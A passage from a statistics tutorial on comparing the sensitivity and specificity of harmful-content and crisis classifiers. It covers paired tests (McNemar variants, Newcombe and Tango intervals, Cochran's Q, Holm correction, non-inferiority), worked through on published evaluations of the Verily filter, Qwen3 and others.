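Here the two standard errors are 1.09 and 1.36 points and *r* is 0.65, so the standard error of the difference is 1.05 points. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a share equal to *r*. (Miller's own worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

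In real tests, too, two models' intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a significant difference. Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, asked five language models 1,365 multiple-choice questions about MRI scanning. The Wilson intervals for GPT-5.4 (96.0% to 97.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (94.0% to 96.2%) overlap, but the paired test for those two gave a p-value of 0.0018. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly, which Radau describes as consistent with their overlapping intervals.

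Latif and colleagues compared the same Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. For the 4B model, 18.9% of answers were unsafe with thinking and 16.4% without. The two Wilson intervals overlap, and an unpaired test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.057, but the paired p-value was below 0.001. Part of this difference arises because the paired test used only the 1,604 prompts that had an answer in both modes, where the gap was 3.2 points instead of 2.5. Even with that larger gap, an unpaired test would have given a p-value of about 0.02.

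A clear gap between the two classifiers' confidence intervals indicates a difference in sensitivity, however correlated their results are, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

### McNemar's test as a coin toss

A's sensitivity minus B's equals the share of positives that only A catches minus the share that only B catches, because the messages both catch cancel out. If the two classifiers are equally sensitive, those shares are equal, and each of the 18 discordant pairs is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin.

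The test therefore asks how often 18 tosses would split 15 to 3 or more unevenly.

1. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 equally likely sequences of 18 tosses.
2. The number with no heads is 1, with one head 18, with two heads 153 and with three heads 816, which makes 988 in all.
3. The split could have favoured either classifier, so the count doubles to 1,976.
4. The p-value is 1,976/262,144 = 0.0075.

This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Fay (2020) explains in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* that the test uses only the discordant pairs, which here are the messages that one classifier catches and the other misses. It ignores the other 382 of the 400 messages because a message that both classifiers catch, or both miss, doesn't show which of them is better. Those messages do affect the size of the difference, which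 is a proportion of all 400.

### The exact, mid-p and chi-squared versions

Software offers several versions of the test. For A and B they give:

| Version | p-value |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0075 |
| Mid-p | 0.0044 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0047 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.0095 |

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. The chance of exactly three heads is 816/262,144, or 0.0031. Halving it at both ends of the distribution lowers the p-value by 0.0031, from 0.0075 to 0.0044. The formula is worth checking before programming it, because an appendix to *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the mid-p version to compare text classifiers, prints it with only half the necessary subtraction, which would give 0.0060 here.

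The chi-squared version replaces the exact probabilities with a bell curve. In *m* fair tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √*m*. The observed difference of 12 is therefore 12/√18 = 2.83 standard deviations from zero. Squaring that gives the usual statistic:

(15 − 3)²/(15 + 3) = 144/18 = 8.0.

The continuity correction reduces the difference from 12 to 11 before squaring, which brings the result closer to the exact version.

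In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each of these versions would find a difference at the 5% level when there was none. They covered 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and correlation. They also calculated how many pairs each version would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column averages the results for a difference of 25 percentage points.

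| Version | Average error rate | Highest error rate | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | 49 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 1.90% | 3.57% | 50 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Chi-squared | 4.30% | 5.37% | 42 |

The exact version is too conservative. Its error rate never reached 4%, although the test allows 5%, and it needed about a sixth more pairs than the plain chi-squared version. The chi-squared version's error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by much. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version for any situation, and the chi-squared version for people who can accept those small excesses. They advise against ever reporting the exact version or the continuity correction.

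*TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. But the software library that Chandrahas describes uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected version above that, and Fagerland and colleagues reject both. The library's users won't report too many false differences, but they will miss some real ones.

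There is still a case for the exact version when very few pairs are discordant. If all the discordant pairs favour A, the p-values are:

| Discordant pairs, all favouring A | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

Four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so calling a 4–0 split significant looks reckless. Fagerland and colleagues found low error rates for the chi-squared version, but those rates are averages over every number of discordant pairs the test might produce, and many of those numbers make a false claim less likely. A regulator deciding a case on four discordant pairs may reasonably care more about the one-in-eight chance. Mid-p is the sensible default for most comparisons. The report should name the version used, and the tester should choose it before seeing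 the results.

### How large the difference is

The p-value of 0.0075 is strong evidence that A and B differ in sensitivity, but it doesn't measure how much better A is. The same 15–3 split in a test of 4,000 positives would give the same p-value, but the difference would be 0.3 percentage points instead of 3. A difference of 0.3 points isn't worth much extra money to a buyer, so the report should give the difference and its confidence interval first.

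The simplest interval for a paired difference is the Wald interval. With *b* messages caught by A alone, *c* by B alone and *n* positives, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

For A and B, the standard error is √(18 − 0.36)/400 = 4.2/400, or 1.05 percentage points, as before. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.05, or 0.9 to 5.1 points. Among 1,000 harmful messages, A would catch about 30 more than B, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 51.

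This interval has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single sensitivity. If A and B agreed on every message, it would run from zero to zero, as if the test had proved them identical. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated the coverage of ten methods for 9,100 combinations of sample size (10 to 100) and true proportions. The Wald interval contained the true difference 85.4% of the time on average, and in the worst case almost never. A method that combines two Wilson intervals averaged 96.7% coverage, with a worst case of 90.3%.

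Newcombe's method takes the distance from each sensitivity to the ends of its Wilson interval, then allows for the correlation. For A and B:

1. A's interval extends 2.60 points below its sensitivity and 1.74 above. B's extends 3.08 below and 2.28 above.
2. The correlation is (365 × 17 − 15 × 3)/√(380 × 20 × 368 × 32) = 6,160/9,460 = 0.65. When the numerator is positive, Newcombe first subtracts half the number of messages from it, but never takes it below zero. That gives 5,960/9,460 = 0.63.
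3. The lower end combines the distance below A with the distance above B: 3.0 − √(2.60² − 2 × 0.63 × 2.60 × 2.28 + 2.28²) = 0.9 points.
4. The upper end combines the other two distances: 3.0 + √(3.08² − 2 × 0.63 × 3.08 × 1.74 + 1.74²) = 5.4 points.

Tango's interval, published the same year, applies Wilson's reasoning to paired differences. For A and B it runs from 1.0 to 5.4 points. It takes a computer to calculate, but a report can use it alongside the chi-squared version of McNemar's test without contradicting itself. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for statistical programmers, points out that the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant.

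All three intervals lead to the same decision here, but they can disagree in a close case. PSI AIMS works through an invented trial of 46 patients with 15 discordant pairs in one direction and six in the other. The chi-squared p-value is 0.0495, and Tango's interval excludes zero by 0.04 percentage points. A newer method that also corrects for skewness and a small bias in the variance gives an interval that includes zero. *Paired contrasts*, the documentation for the R package ratesci, which calculates all of these, recommends the newer method, though the paper describing that method is still under review. A buyer shouldn't base a decision on which side of zero the limit of an interval falls when the margin is this narrow.

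### Why the report has to print the discordant counts

A report that gives only "A caught 380 of 400 and B caught 368 of 400" omits how many messages each classifier caught that the other missed, and the paired test depends on those counts. The same totals could arise if A alone caught 30 messages, B alone caught 18, both caught 350 and neither caught two. The difference is still 3.0 points, but the exact p-value is now 0.11. A and B miss mostly different messages in this case, so a paired test has hardly any advantage over an unpaired one.

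Readers who have only the totals can still work out the range of possible results. The number of messages that only A caught must be 12 higher than the number that only B caught. The number that only B caught can be anywhere from 0 to 20, because A missed 20 messages.

| Caught by A alone | Caught by B alone | Exact p-value | 95% Wald interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 | 1.3 to 4.7 points |
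| 15 | 3 | 0.0075 | 0.9 to 5.1 points |
| 21 | 9 | 0.043 | 0.3 to 5.7 points |
| 30 | 18 | 0.11 | −0.4 to 6.4 points |
| 32 | 20 | 0.13 | −0.5 to 6.5 points |

The p-value therefore lies between about 0.0005 and 0.13, and it stays below 0.05 only if B alone caught nine or fewer.

Sometimes the range of possible p-values is enough to show whether the difference is significant. If A had caught 390 and B 360, the p-value would be below 0.0001 even if they had no misses in common. If A had caught 380 and B 376, the p-value could not be below 0.125. The totals are inconclusive mainly for moderate differences, which are common among competing products.

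Chandrahas faced this problem with nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions, for which only the overall scores were public. He used an unpaired test and called the result conservative, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. That is usually true of language models, but the overall scores don't guarantee it. For A and B, the unpaired p-value of 0.085 is lower than the 0.13 that a paired test would give if they had no misses in common.

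Readers can sometimes work out the discordant counts from other published figures. Latif and colleagues give the number of pairs, the difference and the exact p-value for each comparison, but not the discordant counts. For the 8B version of Qwen3, they report a difference of 1.72 points on 1,626 prompts and an exact p-value of 0.0535. The difference corresponds to 28 prompts. The only discordant counts that differ by 28 and give that p-value are 112 prompts with an unsafe answer only when thinking was on and 84 with one only when it was off.

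Latif and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of 0.06 to 3.44 points, which excludes zero, but their exact test gives a p-value of 0.054, which isn't significant at the 5% level. They attribute the conflict to the two procedures, which can disagree near a threshold. With discordant counts of 112 and 84, the chi-squared statistic is 28²/196 = 4.0, which gives p = 0.0455, and the mid-p version gives 0.046. Both agree with the interval, so the conflict arises because the exact test is conservative. The evidence is equally weak at 0.046 and 0.054, and a reader who had seen the two counts could have judged that directly.

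### Testing positives and negatives separately

A comparison of sensitivity, or recall, should use only the positives. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* does this for drug screening, where the positives are the active compounds. Both algorithms are tested on the same active compounds, so the recall data are fully paired and McNemar's test applies. Testers can compare specificity in the same way on the negatives.

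Running one test on all the messages can hide differences in both sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Suppose A and B also screen 1,000 harmless messages. A raises 20 false alarms and B raises eight, with five in common, so A alone is wrong on 15 harmless messages and B alone on three. Over all 1,400 messages, A alone is right on 18 (15 harmful and three harmless), and B alone is also right on 18 (three harmful and 15 harmless). A test of overall accuracy therefore gives a p-value of 1, although A catches significantly more harmful messages and raises significantly more false alarms.

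We would expect that pattern if A had a lower threshold. The buyer can't conclude from a significant gain in sensitivity that A is the better classifier without also comparing specificity. If both classifiers produce scores, the tester can use development data to set thresholds that give them the same false-positive rate, then compare their sensitivities on the test set.

McNemar's test can't compare positive predictive values. Those depend on the messages that each classifier flagged, and the two classifiers flag different ones.

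### Matching the test to the design

The right analysis depends on how the tester collected the results.

| Design | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| Both classifiers on the same independent positives | McNemar's test and a Newcombe or Tango interval |
| Each classifier on its own random sample from the same source | Unpaired test of two proportions |
| Rival's totals published for the same test set | Range of possible paired results |
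| Rival's figure from a different test set | Usually no valid test |
| Same positives, written as variants of shared seeds | Differences added up by seed, then resampled or tested by seed |
| Same positives, several runs of each classifier | Verdicts averaged for each positive, then compared |

When two classifiers are run on the same inputs, an unpaired test usually has less power than a paired one. *Biostatistics*, an article on two-by-two tables, gives the example of 156 patients before and after spinal surgery. The number who could walk more than 500 metres rose from 63 to 80, with 37 patients improving and 20 getting worse. McNemar's test, which is paired, gives a p-value of 0.024, whereas an unpaired test would have given 0.053.

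For separate samples, the unpaired test is correct only if both are drawn at random from the same source. Vendors normally choose their own test sets, and that choice can affect the result far more than the classifier does. Harsh and colleagues measured Qwen3Guard at 100% on HarmBench and 54.55% on StrongREJECT. If one vendor published the first figure and another published the second, an unpaired test would find a large and highly significant difference between identical products.

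Buyers also make the mistake of treating a published figure as exact. If B's developer has published "92%" from a sample of 400, that figure has its own sampling error, which is ignored when A's interval is compared with 92%. The interval starts at 92.4%, so it excludes 92%, and the matching test gives a p-value of 0.027. An unpaired test that includes B's sampling error gives a p-value of 0.085.

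#### Clustered pairs

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Variants of one seed prompt are not, which is also a problem when estimating a single sensitivity. Suppose the 400 positives are five variants of each of 80 seeds. The 15 positives that only A caught might be all five variants of three seeds, and the three that only B caught might all come from one other seed. Three seeds against one is far weaker evidence for A than 15 independent messages against three.

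Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences uses each seed's net result, the number of variants only A caught minus the number only B caught. The net result is +5 for three seeds, −3 for one and 0 for the other 76, which averages 0.15. The squared distances from that average sum to 82.2, so the standard error is √82.2/400, or 2.27 points, more than double the 1.05 points found by treating the messages as independent. The interval becomes −1.4 to 7.4 points.

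Even that formula is unreliable when only four seeds show any difference, so a permutation test is safer. If A and B were equally good, each seed's net result would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The four results can take 16 combinations of signs, and four of those give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 12, so the p-value is 4/16 = 0.25. With four seeds, the p-value cannot be lower than 2/16, however many variants of each seed the tester writes.

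#### Repeated runs

Counting five runs of each classifier as 2,000 independent pairs exaggerates the evidence. If A and B each gave the same verdict on an input in every run, the discordant counts would rise to 75 and 15, and the chi-squared statistic would rise from 8 to 40. The p-value would fall from 0.0047 to less than one in a billion.

As with a single sensitivity, the tester should first average each classifier's verdicts on each positive, then subtract one classifier's average from the other's. Miller's paired standard error is the standard deviation of the resulting 400 differences divided by √400. McNemar's test no longer applies, because the differences can be fractions, but the confidence interval is just as easy to report.

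When each model is run only once, some discordant pairs are noise. In Radau's test, GPT-5.4 gave different answers to 17 of the 1,365 questions across two runs, even at a temperature of zero. The p-value for its comparison with Sonnet 4.6 implies that exactly one of the two models was right on roughly 60 questions, so run-to-run variation could account for a fair number of those. This noise favours each model about equally and does not invalidate McNemar's test, but it makes a real difference harder to detect.

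#### Missing verdicts

Each pair needs a verdict from both classifiers, and dropping incomplete pairs can change the result, as it did in the comparison of Qwen3's thinking modes. If a classifier times out or gives an unreadable answer, the real product usually lets the message through unflagged. In that case, counting the failure as a miss is more accurate than dropping the pair. Testers should report how many pairs were incomplete and how they handled them.

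### How many shared positives a comparison needs

The number of positives needed depends on the true difference *δ* and on the share of positives that will be discordant, *ψ*. If there were no difference, the standard error would be √(*ψ*/*n*). With a difference of *δ*, it is √((*ψ* − *δ*²)/*n*), which follows from the variance formula in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*. For an 80% chance of a significant result, *δ* must equal 1.96 of the first standard error plus 0.84 of the second. Solving for *n* gives

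*n* = (1.96√*ψ* + 0.84√(*ψ* − *δ*²))²/*δ*².

For A and B, *δ* is 0.03 and *ψ* is 18/400 = 0.045. The numerator is (0.416 + 0.176)² = 0.351, and dividing it by 0.0009 gives about 390 positives.

An unpaired comparison of the same two classifiers would need about 1,060 positives for each, or 2,120 in all. If experts have to write and label every harmful prompt, a team may be able to afford only the paired comparison.

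The formula matches the chi-squared version. The mid-p version needs slightly more positives, and the exact version needs noticeably more. The R function powerPaired2x2, in the software Fay describes, calculates power for paired designs.

Predicting *ψ* is the hard part. If A's sensitivity is 95% and B's is 92%, *ψ* can be anything from 3%, if A catches everything that B does, to 13%, if they never miss the same input.

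| Discordant share | Shared positives needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 3% | 260 |
| 4.5% | 390 |
| 7.5% | 650 |
| 12% | 1,040 |
| 13% | 1,130 |

Two classifiers trained on similar data probably miss similar messages, which would put them near the top of the table. A keyword filter and a language model may have few misses in common and belong near the bottom. Even then, testing both classifiers on the same positives halves the number of prompts someone has to write.

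A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of *ψ*. If five of 100 messages are discordant, the Wilson interval for *ψ* runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, which covers most of the table. A better plan is to start the real test and count the discordant pairs partway through, without looking at which classifier caught them. A colleague can count them and report only the total. If the total is higher than expected, the tester can add more positives. This doesn't raise the error rate of the exact test, because the total doesn't show which classifier is ahead.

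## Comparing several classifiers or categories, and claiming no difference

A test of three classifiers allows three paired comparisons, and a test of 14 allows 91. If all 14 were equally good and the tester judged each pair at the 5% level, four or five pairs would, on average, appear to differ by chance. Splitting the positives by kind of harm multiplies the comparisons and leaves fewer messages for each one. The comparison of mental-health filters by Nelson and colleagues raises both problems and also shows how easily readers mistake a non-significant difference for no difference.

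### The Verily study

Verily, a health-technology company, built a two-stage crisis filter. The first stage decides whether a message shows a mental-health crisis, and the second sorts the flagged messages into eight kinds, such as suicide, psychosis and neglect. In October 2025, Nelson and colleagues compared the filter with OpenAI's Omni moderation model and NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which showed a crisis according to clinicians. They repeated the comparison on 794 clinician-labelled messages about mental health from NVIDIA's Aegis safety dataset. The printed rates imply that 398 of those showed a crisis and 396 did not.

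| Dataset and filter | Misses | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verily's dataset (900 crisis, 900 other)** | | | | |
| Verily | 9 | 99.0% (98.1–99.5%) | 7 | 99.2% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 217 | 75.9% (73.0–78.6%) | 220 | 75.6% |
| OpenAI Omni | 523 | 41.9% (38.7–45.1%) | 1 | 99.9% |
| **Aegis (398 crisis, 396 other)** | | | | |
| Verily | 7 | 98.2% (96.4–99.1%) | 56 | 85.9% |
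| NVIDIA NeMo | 37 | 90.7% (87.4–93.2%) | 45 | 88.6% |
| OpenAI Omni | 47 | 88.2% (84.6–91.0%) | 40 | 89.9% |

Verily's filter had the highest sensitivity on both datasets, but its lead was much smaller on Aegis, which Verily did not create. It led NeMo by 23 points on Verily's own dataset and by 7.5 on Aegis, and it led OpenAI's model by 57 points and 10 points respectively. On Aegis it also raised the most false alarms, although the abstract describes its performance as superior on both datasets.

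Verily funded the study, and eight of the researchers worked for the company and held equity in it. These ties don't make the counts wrong, but Verily also supplied the main dataset and defined the categories, some of which the rival filters were never built to detect. The newsletter Inflection Weekly reports in *Issue #001* (2026) that the study has since appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine. The filter is now called the Verily Mental Health Guardrail, but the headline sensitivity and specificity are the same.

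### Cochran's Q

Nelson and colleagues first used Cochran's Q, which tests whether three or more classifiers run on the same items all have the same sensitivity (or specificity). It extends the chi-squared version of McNemar's test, which squares the difference between two classifiers' misses and divides by the number of messages on which they disagree. For three classifiers with *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ misses, the formula reduces to

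Q = ((*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*m*₁ − *m*₃)² + (*m*₂ − *m*₃)²)/*D*,

where *D* is the number of positives on which the three verdicts are not unanimous. If the classifiers are equally sensitive, Q exceeds 5.99 in about 5% of large tests.

For filters with 9, 217 and 523 misses, the squared pairwise differences add up to 401,096. The misses total 749, so the filters disagreed on at most 749 messages, and Q is at least 535 however the misses overlap.

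A significant Cochran's Q shows that some classifiers differ, but not which ones. For false alarms on Verily's dataset, Q is at least 409, and NeMo's 220 false alarms account for nearly all of that. Q would have been about as large if the other two filters had raised the same number as each other. Nelson and colleagues therefore compared the filters in pairs with McNemar's test.

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

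The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Dividing the cut-off by three instead, from 0.05 to 0.017, gives the same results. The chance of at least one false finding is then at most 5%, even if the comparisons are related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences:

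1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, so that the largest stays as it is.
3. If a result is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.

The multiplier can shrink after a difference passes the stricter test because, if that difference is real, fewer comparisons remain that could produce a false finding. If it isn't real, it is itself a false finding, and the first step already limits the chance of that to 5%.

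### Reconstructing one p-value

According to the abstract, Verily's filter had significantly higher specificity than NeMo but not than OpenAI's model (p = 0.094). Verily's filter had lower specificity than OpenAI's model, with seven false alarms to OpenAI's one, but a reader could take the abstract to mean that it was slightly higher.

The totals leave only two possibilities. If both filters wrongly flagged the same message, there are six discordant messages, all flagged only by Verily's filter. If OpenAI's single false alarm was on a different message, there are eight, seven flagged only by Verily's filter and one only by OpenAI's.

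| Version of McNemar's test | 6–0 split | 6–0, times three | 7–1 split | 7–1, times three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.031 | **0.094** | 0.070 | 0.211 |
| Mid-p | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.117 |
| Chi-squared | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.102 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.041 | 0.124 | 0.077 | 0.231 |

Only one of the 16 values rounds to 0.094, so the researchers almost certainly ran the exact test on a 6–0 split and multiplied the result by three. This is an inference, but it agrees with a note to their results that describes the pairwise tests as Bonferroni-corrected.

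The caption to one of their charts, however, gives the cut-off as 0.017, which is also Bonferroni-corrected, so a reader who compares 0.094 with it corrects twice. That makes no difference here, but an original p-value of 0.01 would be significant under either correction alone and not under both, because the adjusted value, 0.03, is above 0.017. A report should therefore specify whether its p-values are adjusted and by what method, and include the discordant counts so that readers can repeat the calculation.

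Whether Verily's filter and OpenAI's model differ significantly in specificity depends on the correction method. The other two comparisons, 7 against 220 and 1 against 220, have p-values far below 0.0001. The p-value for Verily against OpenAI is the largest of the three, so Holm's method leaves it at 0.031. By that method, OpenAI's model has a significantly lower false-alarm rate.

With exactly three classifiers, pairwise tests that follow a significant Cochran's Q need no further correction in principle. If all three classifiers are equally good, Q is significant only 5% of the time. If just two are equal, only one pair can produce a false finding. The argument fails with four classifiers, because there can then be two separate pairs of equal classifiers.

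### Small categories

Nelson and colleagues also broke their results down by kind of crisis. Each kind had between 113 and 137 messages, and some messages belonged to more than one kind. The published counts imply that Verily's filter was credited with a hit only when it named the right kind, while any flag from a rival counted as a hit. Readers can work out how often Verily's filter raised any flag from the separate results for its two stages.

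| Kind of crisis | Messages | Verily, right kind | Verily, any flag | NeMo, any flag | OpenAI, any flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 126 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 67.5% |
| Self-harm | 131 | 93.9% | 100% | 84.0% | 70.2% |
| Violence towards others | 119 | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Substance misuse | 137 | 94.2% | 100% | 91.2% | 35.0% |
| Abuse | 134 | 98.5% | 100% | 94.8% | 49.3% |
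| Eating disorders | 125 | 88.0% | 96.0% | 58.4% | 27.2% |
| Psychosis | 130 | 96.2% | 100% | 68.5% | 20.8% |
| Neglect | 113 | 94.7% | 99.1% | 51.3% | 9.7% |

NeMo appears to detect violence better than Verily's filter in the published figures (100% versus 99.2%), but the two tie if any flag counts as a detection for both.

The abstract gives a sensitivity of 91.7% to 99.2% for Verily's filter on particular kinds of crisis. That range covers only the second stage, which did not receive the nine crisis messages that the first stage missed. Five of those nine were about eating disorders. For the system as a whole, the lowest sensitivity for any kind of crisis is 88.0%.

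The specificities by category are even less comparable. NeMo's is 53.4% for abuse because it flagged 776 messages that were not about abuse. But 556 of those 776 showed some other crisis, so NeMo was right to flag them. (The table prints the 776 under false negatives, which must be a slip, since only 134 messages were about abuse.)

According to Nelson and colleagues, the intended use of both rivals covers suicide, self-harm and violence, but not neglect or psychosis. Verily's lead on suicide is large enough to be statistically significant however the classifiers' misses overlap, but much of its overall lead comes from kinds of crisis that its rivals aren't intended to detect. Hu found a similar pattern in *Safety-Flag*, a 2026 benchmark that ran general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models on the same items. Several of the guard models missed more of the harmful items outside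 the areas that their documentation covers. A fair report gives the comparison for the shared categories first and the results for the other categories separately.

Even 125 positives give a wide interval. Verily's filter missed 15 of the 125 messages about eating disorders, so its sensitivity was 88.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 81.1% to 92.6%.

The lowest of several results is also likely to be below the true sensitivity by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true sensitivity of 95% for each of eight categories, and a test has 125 positives in each. On average, the lowest of the eight results will be about 92%. A developer who sees only that figure may try to fix a weakness that doesn't exist.

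The result for eating disorders is probably not just bad luck. If sensitivity were 95% in every category, the chance of 15 or more misses would be about 0.15% in a category chosen beforehand and about 1.2% in the worst of the eight. To allow for all eight categories, the tester can calculate each interval at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/8, or 99.4%, by using 2.73 instead of 1.96 in Wilson's formula. For eating disorders this gives 77.8% to 93.9%, which is still entirely below 95%.

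Corrections for multiple comparisons make differences in very small categories almost impossible to detect. Radau divided the MRI test into nine categories, one with only 20 questions, and multiplied the p-values for each pair of models by nine. With the exact test, a significant result then requires at least nine discordant questions, and if there are exactly nine, the same model must be right on all of them. In the category with 20 questions, a model with a perfect score would differ significantly only from one that scored 55% or less.

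### When to correct

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A developer that will advertise any category in which its classifier beats a rival should correct for all the categories tested, because each one adds another chance of finding an advantage that isn't real. If the developer names one comparison as the main one before the test, that comparison needs no correction.

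A claim that requires every comparison to succeed needs no correction for multiple comparisons. A developer can claim "more sensitive than both rivals" only if both comparisons succeed, so adding the second rival makes it harder to pass by luck. The same applies to "at least 95% sensitive in all eight categories". Such claims are also harder for the developer to establish when they are true. If the results are independent, a classifier with a 90% chance of passing each category has only about a 43% chance of passing all eight.

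Testers must also decide which comparisons to correct for together. Radau corrected for nine categories within each pair of models, but five models make ten pairs. If none of the models differed in any category, the chance of a false finding would be up to 5% for each pair, which gives an average of up to half a false finding across all ten. That is acceptable for a general survey but not for a regulator's decision about one model. Either way, the report should give the total number of comparisons.

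A weakness that turns up in one category is worth reporting even if nobody planned to test for it. The tester should label the finding exploratory, show the results for all the categories beside it, and confirm it on new prompts. The tester can't confirm it on the original prompts, because the results on those prompts are the reason for picking that category.

### "Not significantly different" does not mean equal

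If classifier A catches 19 of 20 positive messages and B catches 15 of those 19 and no others, their sensitivities are 95% and 75%. With four discordant pairs, the exact p-value is 0.125. A tester could report that the classifiers "did not differ significantly" even though B missed five times as many messages, and the smaller the test, the easier this is to report.

Even a large test can fail to rule out a meaningful difference. Radau calls GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 "statistically indistinguishable" because the p-value for the difference was 0.48. They answered 1,325 and 1,319 of 1,365 questions correctly, and the p-value implies that between 50 and 70 questions were answered correctly by only one model. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about 0.7 points in favour of Opus to about 1.6 points in favour of GPT-5.4. With error rates near 3%, a 1.6-point difference would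 mean that Opus makes about 50% more errors than GPT-5.4.

Inflection Weekly describes Verily's filter as significantly more sensitive than its two rivals "at comparable specificity". The specificity claim is wrong for NeMo, whose specificity was 24 points lower. For OpenAI's model, the claim presumably rests on the p-value of 0.094. OpenAI's specificity was 0.7 points higher on that dataset, and with a 6–0 split, Tango's 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

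Whether a difference of 0.7 points is "comparable" depends on how rare crises are. Nelson and colleagues project that if 0.5% of messages show a crisis, 68% of the flags from OpenAI's model would be correct but only 38% of those from Verily's filter. Both projections are uncertain, with intervals of 30% to 95% for OpenAI's model and 20% to 57% for Verily's filter.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

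To claim that a new classifier is no worse than the old one, a tester needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of sensitivity that would still count as "no worse". The tester sets this margin before the test, then uses the results to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the old classifier's sensitivity minus the new one's. If the whole interval is below the margin, the new classifier is non-inferior. Whether the two differ significantly is a separate question.

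The table shows four possible results for classifier A and a cheaper replacement, with a margin of two percentage points.

| Positives | Caught by A alone | Caught by the replacement alone | A's lead (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 13 | 11 | 0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) | No | Not shown |
| 1,600 | 52 | 44 | 0.5 (−0.7 to 1.7) | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 122 | 82 | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | Yes | Yes |
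| 400 | 15 | 3 | 3.0 (0.9 to 5.1) | Yes | Not shown |

In the first row, the difference is small and not significant, but the replacement could still be 2.9 points worse. With four times as many positives, the result is conclusive. In the third row, the replacement is significantly worse than A but still non-inferior, because the loss is smaller than the maximum the buyer agreed to accept.

If the two classifiers truly have the same sensitivity and disagree on a share *ψ* of the positives, an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority requires about 7.85*ψ*/margin² positives. If they disagree on 6% of the positives and the margin is two points, the test needs about 1,180 positives. Halving the margin to one point raises this to about 4,700.

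The margin should depend on how many misses the buyer can accept. If the old classifier misses 50 of every 1,000 harmful messages, a margin of two percentage points allows the new one to miss almost 70, an increase of up to 40%. For a classifier like Verily's, with 99% sensitivity, the same margin would let misses rise from 10 to almost 30.

Easy prompts can produce a false claim of non-inferiority. The replacement in the last row failed to show non-inferiority on 400 positives. If the tester adds 1,600 blatant prompts that both classifiers catch, the 18 discordant pairs stay the same, but the old classifier's lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.0. The replacement now passes the non-inferiority test, although it is no better at catching difficult prompts. The plan should therefore set the mix of prompts in advance, as well as the margin.

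Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. A developer could show that each of five successive versions is within two points of the one before, while sensitivity falls by almost ten points overall. Comparing every version with the same original prevents this.

An equivalence test is used to show that two classifiers differ by less than the margin in either direction. It suits a developer who has compressed a model to run faster and wants to confirm that it behaves the same. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which show equivalence when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin. For GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, that interval is no wider than about −0.6 to 1.5 points, so Radau's data would support equivalence within two points but not within one. He could have claimed equivalence within two points only if he had chosen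 that margin before seeing the results.

### Gains that come from a lower threshold

A classifier can have higher sensitivity than its rival simply because it flags more. Hu tested language models as moderators on seven public collections, each with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. Four of the models show the problem:

| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
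| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% |

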